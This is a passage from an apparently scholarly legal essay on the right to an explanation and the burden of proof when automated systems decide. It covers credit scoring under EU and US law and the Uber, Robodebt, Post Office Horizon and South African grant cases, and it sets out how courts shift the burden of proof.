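On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A woman whose lender bought her 14% score from an agency could therefore ask the agency to explain it. If the Court had ruled otherwise, applicants might have been unable to get an explanation, because the agency that knew how the score worked would not have owed them one, and the lender that did owe them one lacked that knowledge.

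The ruling makes it harder for a supplier and its customer to keep referring applicants to each other, but whether it applies still depends on how heavily the customer relied on the score. A lender that refuses everyone above 10% clearly relies on it heavily. Another lender might have an officer review each application first and claim that the software only advises her. That claim is hard to believe if she almost never reverses a refusal, but it is much more credible if she reverses one in five, and Article 22 may then not apply.

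Lenders can therefore avoid the strictest duties by adding a person to the process, even though the experiments on advice showed that this person may catch few mistakes. The Dutch data protection authority has tried to limit this, arguing in a 2025 consultation draft that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

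### What the explanation has to contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract costing ten euros a month to a customer identified in court papers as CK. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the company had relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which failed to give CK meaningful information about how it had assessed her. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

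The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the firm must explain the method it really followed in the case, clearly enough for the customer to see what information about her went into the assessment and what part it played. She must be able to use the explanation to challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm, or a description of every step in the calculation, is not enough, because hardly anyone could understand either. The Court suggested that it could help to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

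After this ruling, nobody can easily maintain that Article 15 gives people only a general account. The lender in the loan case might comply with a letter like this:

> Our software estimated a 14% chance that you would not repay, and we refuse everyone above 10%. Your late payments and the time you took to complete the form raised the estimate most. With two fewer late payments, it would have been 8%.

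The letter would let the woman check her payment record, but it doesn't explain why slowness should count against her. The Court required an explanation of which data the firm used and how, but a lender could argue that this doesn't have to include why the data are relevant.

The EU's data protection authorities have endorsed guidelines that go further. According to the list Górski quotes from the guidelines, an organisation should explain why it considers each category of data pertinent and why the resulting profile is relevant to the decision. A lender that followed them would have to justify using form time or admit that it can't. But guidelines do not bind courts, so the woman can't be sure that a judge would require such an explanation.

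Under Dun & Bradstreet, an organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country's law can't generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The lender can still keep some of its formula from the woman, but it can't decide by itself that she will see nothing. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores.

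### A regulator's attempt to fill in the details

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on the right to an explanation. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the draft describes two kinds of explanation. Organisations must always make a general one available, for example in a privacy statement. When someone asks about her own case, the organisation must also tell her which of her data it used, how it weighted them, what the intermediate steps were, and how all this led to the outcome.

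The draft's example of bad wording is a letter telling a loan applicant that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". A better letter would say that the lender rejected her application and that the size of the loan was the most important factor. This is far clearer, but the applicant still can't tell whether she should ask for 500 euros less or 15,000 euros less, or why the lender thinks a smaller loan would be safer. The draft also cites an Amsterdam ruling that explanations should avoid words such as "may" and "possibly", which let an organisation list factors without saying which ones counted.

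The authority is sceptical of the explanation methods themselves. Its draft discusses SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, and cites a study which found that no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for a person to check it. Organisations may therefore have to add information of their own. A language model's account of its own output does not count as an explanation, which is consistent with evidence that such accounts often leave out what changed the model's answer.

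The authority doubts that an adequate technique exists for the most opaque models, and it wants organisations to check whether they can meet the duty before they start using such a model. A lender that could not meet it would have to choose a more readable model or stop automating the decision. Rudin reached much the same conclusion from arguments about accuracy, whereas here it follows from what the lender owes the applicant. The authority planned to publish its final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's conference notice, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

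### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over how it blocked drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated accounts if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

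The case began in France, where a human rights association complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It found that no human had taken part in the deactivations, which breached Article 22, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about automated decisions, which breached Article 13. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has since stopped these practices.

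Uber disputes much of this, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivation, and that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

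The authority based the fine on turnover. PPC Land calculates that it came to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a maximum of 4%. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about 6.5 million euros per driver, but the 126 covers only one year and leaves out drivers whom Uber suspended over suspected fraud, so it is a poor guide to how many people the practice affected.

Uber would still have faced part of the fine if it had explained its decisions better, because it breached Article 22 by letting software make them alone. A driver given a perfect explanation of his rating would still have lost his income without anyone looking at his case. The fine does not compensate the drivers, but Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

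### Newer European rights

Loan applicants gain a further right under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. The lender must again give the explanation, but this duty arises much more easily. Automated processing only has to play a part in assessing whether someone can repay, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an officer approve the result. The applicant can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. Each member state sets its own penalties for lenders that refuse.

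Another part of the directive may help the woman more than the explanation. Górski points out that it requires lenders to assess applicants on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The time someone spends on a form is hardly a financial circumstance. A lender might reply that it indicates one, but the lender would then have to say which one, and it doesn't know.

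Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. A person affected by a decision can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision from the organisation using the system. This right applies if the organisation based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require that the software decided alone.

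It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The original Act applied it from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers later amended the Act to postpone the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that they adopted the AI part of the amending package on 29 June 2026. Article 86 belongs to the chapter on enforcement and is not among the postponed duties, so on a literal reading it already applies.

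But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the same chapter as the postponed duties. An employer could argue that its software will not count as high-risk until December 2027, so a rejected jobseeker who relied on Article 86 before then would risk losing. The uncertainty matters less for loans. As Górski explains, Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and the Consumer Credit Directive does so for credit.

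In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that the new text would let an organisation decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. An early compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

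The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its position too. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the changes as proposals on 10 November 2026, so Article 22 had not changed by then.

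The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate significant decisions in many more circumstances, as long as they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has given credit applicants one since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision. A lender that breaks the rule may have to pay for any harm it caused and, in an individual lawsuit, up to 10,000 dollars in punitive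 damages.

The lender has to name the main factors that actually counted against the applicant, and "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. If the time the woman took over the form was one of those factors, her notice would have to mention it. Under the regulation's official commentary, however, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. For example, a notice may mention "length of residence" without stating whether it was too short.

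A reason that names only the factor can leave an applicant worse off than no reason at all. In the scoring system Winnie Taylor described, two years at an address earned fewer points than one. An applicant with one year at her address who read "length of residence" would naturally wait another year before reapplying, and would lose three more points.

A modern lender may find it hard to name even the main factors in a decision, since different attribution methods often give different answers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for consumer lending, said in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain its decisions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the statutory duty remained.

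Lenders still have no right to plead complexity after the withdrawal, because the statute has no such exception. The woman can still sue if her lender gives no specific reason, but she can no longer cite the Bureau's reading, and lenders have less reason to fear that the Bureau will act before she sues.

### Secret scores and the US Constitution

Constitutional due process can also entitle people to reasons, but only from public bodies. The state must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or something they already have a legal claim to, such as a secure job or a benefit they have been receiving. Due process requires nothing of a private lender, and even a public one might owe the woman little, because she never had the loan. Two cases about secret scores differ on how far the protection reaches.

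Houston's school district rated its teachers with software that estimated how much each had raised pupils' test results, and used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The company that made the software treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores or check for data-entry errors. If the district discovered a mistake, it could not correct one score alone, because each score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils.

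In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process, but rejected their other claims. He did not order the company to reveal its secrets, reasoning that if a public body can't use a secret method fairly for such important decisions, it should give up the policy instead. The parties settled a few months later, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

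The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned that COMPAS had classed him as high-risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because its developer kept the method secret. The court replied that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the score was not the deciding factor and the judges received written warnings about its limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017. Górski takes the case to show that courts will accept an unexplained system when there is a separate rationale for the decision.

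Two differences partly reconcile the cases: Loomis could check his inputs while the teachers could not, and the Wisconsin court thought his sentence would have been the same without the score. But checking inputs does not reveal whether a program has combined them sensibly. A defendant whose file is accurate might still have a score that is too high because the model was badly suited to people like him, and he would have no way of showing it. The court's view also assumes that judges can tell how much a score has influenced them. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could not reliably set aside biased advice even when shown a heatmap, so there is some reason to doubt a judge's assurance that the score made no difference.

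The Houston ruling is more persuasive on this point because the judge considered whether the people affected could test the result. It is also the weaker precedent, since a trial judge issued it before trial and the case then settled. The Wisconsin decision comes from the state's highest court, though it binds only Wisconsin courts.

### State and city laws on automated decisions

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have given people a broader right to an explanation when AI systems helped to decide matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. An organisation that decided against someone would have had to state its reasons, how much the system had contributed and what kinds of data the system had used. The person could have corrected her data and appealed. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced these duties, so someone who received no reasons could not have sued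 under the Act.

Businesses objected to the law's cost and breadth, and legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with SB 26-189. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the new law also requires organisations to explain consequential decisions, but does not start until 1 January 2027. Until then, a Colorado applicant has to rely on the federal credit statute.

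New York City instead requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have the tools audited for bias and to tell candidates that they use them. A candidate doesn't learn why the software ranked her low, so she has to rely on the auditors.

### Whether people can use the reasons

The woman had four questions when the lender refused her. The European and American credit laws answer them unevenly:

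| Her question | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | US credit statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs moved her score? | Yes, and how the lender used them | Yes, and their effect on the decision | The main ones |
| Why does form time predict default? | No | No | No |
| Why this target and this threshold? | Perhaps, if courts follow the guidelines | Perhaps, as part of the "logic" | No |
| Are the facts right, and should the rule apply to her? | She can see her data and ask for human review | She can ask for human review | No right to a review |

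She gets the best answer to the first question, which she can use mainly to find errors in her file. Nobody is required to answer the second. That is reasonable up to a point, since no lender can report the result of an investigation that hasn't happened. But a lender can then comply fully with the law while relying on a pattern it doesn't understand.

Górski thinks that such explanations are often a "regulatory fiction", in which an organisation formally complies with the law but the applicant gains nothing she can use. He points to studies in which lawyers and other users were unsure how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. He also notes that banks that adopt interpretable models do so mainly to help their own staff improve the models.

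Górski draws a comparison with a court. A Polish judge who consults an expert can't justify a judgment merely by reporting that the expert decided the matter, even though judges rarely depart from expert opinions. Górski would likewise expect a bank that uses a score to set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and to connect them in an argument that the applicant and a supervisor can both follow.

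SmarterArticles also describes a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which finds that most academic work meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. This is a reason to distrust a lender that claims to comply with the law because it has installed SHAP. But the review examined scholarship, so it is little evidence of what refused applicants do with the letters they receive.

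The best defence of the right to an explanation is a case from Finland, where a lender automatically rejected a man's loan application. PPC Land, citing the Dutch authority's draft, reports that he asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could see what was wrong with that without training in statistics. The case started a wider debate in Finland about discrimination by algorithms.

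An explanation like his can help many people who never ask for one. If a lender refuses 1,000 people and only 20 request reasons, 19 may learn nothing useful. But if the twentieth discovers that the lender marks people down for their language, and this rule accounts for 150 of the refusals, his request could lead to a remedy for all 150. Studies that test whether the average reader understands an explanation would not measure this benefit. The Uber case began in a similar way. PersonalData.io helped French drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work, which eventually led to the Dutch investigation.

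The duty can also influence lenders before anybody complains. A manager who has to approve a letter saying "we refused you partly because you filled in our form slowly" may well ask whether the lender wants to use that input. Górski objects to purely technical explanations and wants the law to demand more, so his criticism does not undermine this defence of the duty.

Still, the discrimination in the Finnish case was easy to spot because the explanation listed the objectionable inputs, sex and language. If the lender had instead used the time taken to complete the form, and that time had been a proxy for language, the man would have read that he was too slow and might never have suspected discrimination. People also have to know that they can ask. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention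 in automated decisions.

Lawmakers could make the explanations more useful without asking lenders for their code. They could require a lender to state why it thinks each main factor is relevant, or to say plainly that it doesn't know. If the lender admitted that nobody knows why slow applicants default, the woman could show that admission to the officer who reviews her case and ask why being slow should count against her.

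## Who must prove what when a decision is contested

The officer who reviews the woman's case may read the lender's admission and still refuse her the loan. If she then sues, she will ordinarily have to prove her claim. The same rule protects her if a lender demands 5,000 dollars from her, because the lender has to prove that she borrowed it.

The rule works less well when the other side holds the evidence. Suppose she claims that counting form time puts people who speak English as a second language at a disadvantage. She needs to know how many of them the lender refused, whether form time improved its predictions, and what else it tried. The lender has this information in its files, but she has only a letter.

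A legal system can respond by moving the burden of proof or by giving the person contesting a decision access to the files. Brian Schaffer's parents asked for the burden to be placed on the school district, arguing that it knew far more than they did. The US Supreme Court replied that federal law already let parents see their child's school records and get an independent expert's evaluation at public expense. That answer is fair where people have such rights. In the three cases that follow, people bore the burden of proof without having the evidence they needed to meet it.

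### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australian benefits depend on what a claimant earns each fortnight, but the benefits department often had only a yearly figure from the tax office. Robodebt filled the gap by averaging. For the fruit picker described earlier, it would spread 26,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing and claimed benefits. Suppose the full benefit is 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above 150. Assumed earnings of 1,000 dollars would cut her benefit by 0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = 510 dollars:

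| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | 550 | 40 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | 7,150 | 520 |
| Debt | 0 | 6,630 |

The error doesn't cancel out over the year, because she claimed nothing in the fortnights when averaging understated her earnings. The method works only for people who earn about the same all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the later royal commission, notes that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

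The department asked claimants to explain the difference between the tax office's figure and what they had reported. If they did not reply, or could not show what they had earned each fortnight, the department could use the average. The scheme covered overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry. Someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed five-year-old payslips from a café that had since closed. The department had legal powers to demand payroll records from employers, and its staff had often used them before the scheme began. Averaging saved the department this work and left it to claimants, who had no such powers.

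The department was supposed to establish that a debt existed before recovering it. Tribunal members said so in numerous cases, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued until 2019. The department didn't appeal these decisions, so no higher court told it to stop. A claimant who knew how to challenge a debt could get her own cancelled while the software kept sending letters to everyone else. In November 2019 the government conceded a case in the Federal Court, which declared that averaged income could not by itself support the debt.

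*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised 1.73 billion dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero.

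The commission, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme neither fair nor legal, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes it as concluding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The commission's 57 recommendations included a body with power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. Such a body could have helped, because the problem could be found without searching the software for a hidden flaw. The department knew how averaging worked and could have checked a few hundred cases against payroll records before sending any letters.

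### A presumption that computers work

A prosecutor in England and Wales has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but doesn't have to begin by proving that a computer was working. Courts presume that it was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The defendant therefore has a burden of production: she has to bring some evidence that the computer might have gone wrong, but doesn't have to prove that it did.

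The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, the people who ran its branches, when the Horizon accounting system showed money missing. The system, supplied by Fujitsu, was defective. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, and that some went to prison or killed themselves.

Suppose Horizon shows that a branch should hold 30,000 pounds, but the subpostmaster counts 25,000 and knows she took nothing. To cast doubt on the figure, she has to identify a fault that could create a shortfall and find some sign that it affected her branch. Fujitsu keeps the records of known faults, while she can see only what appears on her own terminal. Without those records, she can only deny the theft, which doesn't distinguish her from a thief.

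In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, saying that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. The Post Office had treated shortfalls shown by Horizon, an unreliable system, as real losses and left defendants to prove otherwise. The court mostly blamed the Post Office's failure to investigate the shortfalls and to disclose what it knew about Horizon. Abolishing the presumption that computers work correctly would not fix that failure. But the presumption made the failure easier to get away with, because a prosecutor who kept quiet about faults did not have to show that the software worked.

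Returning to the rule that applied before 2000 would not be enough. Harris (2025) explains that under that rule, computer evidence was admissible only if a party could show that nobody had misused the computer and that it had been operating properly. But in 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had given no trouble. A Post Office manager could have said the same about Horizon in good faith. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, regards both the old rule and the presumption as outdated.

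In 2021 a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a middle course. Anyone relying on software would first have to disclose its known faults and how the supplier had dealt with them. If that material was incomplete or gave grounds for doubt, that party would have to prove that the problems had not affected the evidence. This rule would have worked well in the Horizon cases, because records of the faults existed. It would have made little difference to a reading from a breathalyser with a clean record, so it need not halt ordinary prosecutions.

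The ministry asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. The Law Gazette reported that the government accepted that the Horizon convictions had exposed the presumption's limitations. Stephen Mason, a barrister who writes on electronic evidence, was among those who replied. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), he refers the ministry to further submissions by Peter Sommer, Alistair Kelman and James Christie. In 2026 the ministry still listed the call for evidence as closed, without an outcome.

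Compensation has moved faster, and Lloyd reports that by 30 September 2026 the government had paid more than 1.7 billion pounds to 14,000 people, or about 120,000 pounds each. The government has also announced an investigation into other software that branches used before Horizon. The Post Office had earlier spent more than 100 million pounds trying to stop subpostmasters proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, and few defendants could have spent even a thousandth of that.

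### An appeal without new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to adults who have almost no income. The social security agency automatically checks applicants against government databases, and checks each month whether more than 624 rand has entered their bank accounts. If a woman's neighbours pay 700 rand into her account for a funeral, the software counts it as her income and she loses the grant. Applicants could appeal, but the rules barred any evidence they had not submitted when they applied, so they had to prove a mistake using only information they had given before it happened.

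Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged these rules. Judge Twala decided largely in their favour in January 2025 (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because officials did not keep them up to date. The government had argued that applicants should correct their own entries, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government. He also objected that the bank check did not consider why money had arrived or that some applicants share an account with relatives.

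Twala declared both checks unconstitutional. He ruled that "income" meant regular money from work, business or investments, and that applicants could bring new evidence on appeal. He also ordered the government to let people apply in person and to plan increases in the grant.

The organisations relied on a 2021 report by researchers and Treasury officials, which suggested that the system was wrongly rejecting 35% of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million of 13 million. The figure was a rough inference from old unemployment data and frequent job changes, not a count. But the agency was better placed than anyone to produce a real count, by investigating a random sample of the people it had refused.

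The judgment also requires the government to justify its policy. Twala quoted an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that an agency whose social policy is challenged must explain why the policy is reasonable, what research it did and which alternatives it considered. The Treasury complained that the organisations' choice of lawsuit gave it no proper chance to supply a record of its reasons. Twala answered that the government had filed several sets of affidavits and could have put its reasons in any of them.

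The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the agency's lawyer acknowledged that outdated data could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the data corrected. He warned that replacing the automated checks with human ones for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". The Treasury said the changes the organisations wanted could cost 93 to 139 billion rand a year.

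The warning about paralysis is unpersuasive because the agency could have staff review only the people who dispute a result. That would be far fewer than all 15 million. The Treasury's estimate depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise, so it does not measure the cost of correcting mistakes. Jason Brickhill, who represents the organisations, argued that a government wanting to limit the number of recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly. It would then have to defend the stricter criteria in public, which is harder than letting faulty data exclude people.

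Another recent decision suggests the appeal court may be cautious about moving the burden. In October 2026 it overturned a housing ruling against the Drakenstein municipality. According to UA.News' *South African court overturns ruling against Drakenstein municipality*, relaying a TimesLIVE report, the court held that the municipality should not have had to prove it acted reasonably before the applicants set out clear facts. The grant case looks stronger on this point, since beneficiaries described their exclusion in affidavits and the agency admits that such errors occur. The court had still not given judgment in the grant case in late November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. An appeal ordinarily suspends a court's orders in South Africa, so applicants must wait to benefit from Twala's ruling.

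### When a disparity calls for a defence

Discrimination law has a well-developed method for moving the burden partway through a case. In 1971 the US Supreme Court held that an employer could break the law with a practice that looked neutral but excluded Black applicants disproportionately, unless the practice was related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Congress wrote the steps into employment law in 1991, and they would work like this for the loan:

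1. *The applicants show a disparity.* The lender approves 700 of every 1,000 applicants who grew up speaking English and 500 of every 1,000 who didn't. The second rate is 71% of the first, which is below the 80% that US agencies have used as a rule of thumb in employment cases. The applicants also have to show that form time causes the gap, and that language here stands in for national origin.
2. *The lender justifies the practice.* It proves that form time helps it predict default and that it needs this information to run its business.
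3. *The applicants show a less harmful alternative.* They prove that if the lender offered a translated form, approvals in the second group would rise to 650 without any increase in losses. If the lender refuses to adopt it, they win.

The second step has caused the most dispute. In 1989 the Supreme Court required employers only to produce evidence of a business justification, and left the burden of persuasion on the employees. Congress reversed this in 1991, so an employer now loses if the evidence about its justification is evenly balanced.

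Under the employment statute, employees usually have to identify the particular practice that harmed them. But if they can show that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, they can challenge the process as a whole. This helps people contest decisions made with an inscrutable model, whose complexity might otherwise keep them from identifying the harmful practice.

Borrowers have more trouble with the first step. Outside mortgage lending, US regulations generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about their race or national origin, so the lender may have no figures to disclose. Researchers can estimate race from names and addresses, but they need the lender's records. A rule that makes the lender justify a disparity doesn't help a borrower who can't find out whether one exists.

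The third step can be equally hard, because only the lender can easily test another model on its own data, and it has little reason to look for one that would lose it the case. Its duty to search among equally accurate models would let a court ask for the results.

US federal agencies have been withdrawing from this kind of case. An executive order in April 2025 directed them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its regulations applying the disparate-impact test to organisations that receive federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out in November 2025 to remove the test from its credit regulation, and in January 2026 the federal housing department proposed deleting its own disparate-impact rules.

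None of this repeals the employment statute. Workers can still sue under it, and people can still sue under state laws that recognise disparate impact. The effect on credit is more serious because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't spell out the test as the employment statute does. Wherever the Bureau's change applies, the woman would have to prove that the lender treated her differently because of her national origin. A lender that had never asked why slow applicants default would then be in a better position than one that had investigated and found that language was the reason. Agency enforcement also matters because an agency, unlike an applicant, can demand a lender's records before making any accusation.

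### The pay system at Danfoss

European courts moved the burden of proof to employers when workers could not see how their pay was calculated, and the same reasoning applies closely to opaque software. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added supplements for things like flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew what they earned but not which supplements they had received or how the company had calculated them. Their union showed that among 157 workers, men earned on average 6.85% more than women.

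In 1989 the Court of Justice held that if a pay system completely lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its pay practice does not discriminate. The lower average didn't prove discrimination, because the men might have had more training. But no woman could compare herself with a man without knowing what either had been paid for. The Court reasoned that workers would have no effective way to enforce equal pay unless the burden of proof shifted to the employer.

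The Court also said that an employer could justify paying more for flexibility or training by showing that these were important for the employee's particular tasks. The employer did not have to give a special justification for rewarding seniority, because experience generally helps people do their work better. If an employer paid for quality of work and women were consistently paid less, the Court thought the employer must have misapplied the criterion, since women as a group could not plausibly be doing worse work.

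EU law now takes a similar approach to access to services such as credit when the claim concerns sex or ethnic origin. An applicant has to establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the lender then has to disprove it. The Finnish applicant could have used the lender's own explanation to establish those facts. A woman who knows only that the lender found her slow would need figures that go beyond her own case.

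The Court of Justice has limited what a rejected job applicant can demand. Galina Meister, a software engineer of Russian origin, applied twice for a job with a German company, which rejected her without interviewing her or giving reasons. The Court held in 2012 that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But it added that a national court could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether the facts were enough to presume discrimination.

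Danfoss fits a secret scoring model almost exactly. It fits less closely when a lender publishes its formula but can't explain it, because that system is partly transparent. A judge following the Court's reasoning would ask whether applicants can tell from the formula what they are paying for. A list of weights for 200 inputs would leave them nearly as helpless as Danfoss's employees were.

### Harm from defective software

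The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives people injured by software a new way to claim compensation. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. As under the older directive, manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

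Suppose software in an infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug, and she suffers brain damage. The manufacturer has the code and the records of earlier faults. Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the pump's display history and a doctor's report. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but it must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from her.

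Article 10 then helps her with proof. The court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- she shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- she shows that the pump obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Once the claimant has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

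If she still faces excessive difficulties in proving her case after disclosure, especially because of scientific or technical complexity, the court also presumes a defect or a causal connection once she shows that it is likely. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, for instance by proving that a nurse had entered the wrong dose.

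The directive compensates people for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to private property, and for the loss of data they do not use for work. Its recitals exclude pure economic loss, such as money lost because a lender refused a loan, and state that discrimination alone does not trigger liability under the directive. Someone who became much sicker after a hospital's software wrongly ranked them last could try to use the directive against the manufacturer. The woman with the loan, the Robodebt claimants and the subpostmasters could not have used it to recover their financial losses.

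The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have come closer to her case. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, and presume in some circumstances that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission's examples included discrimination in recruitment. A claimant would normally still have had to prove the fault, so the woman could not have won merely because nobody could explain her score. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. National rules on fault, which differ between countries, therefore still apply.

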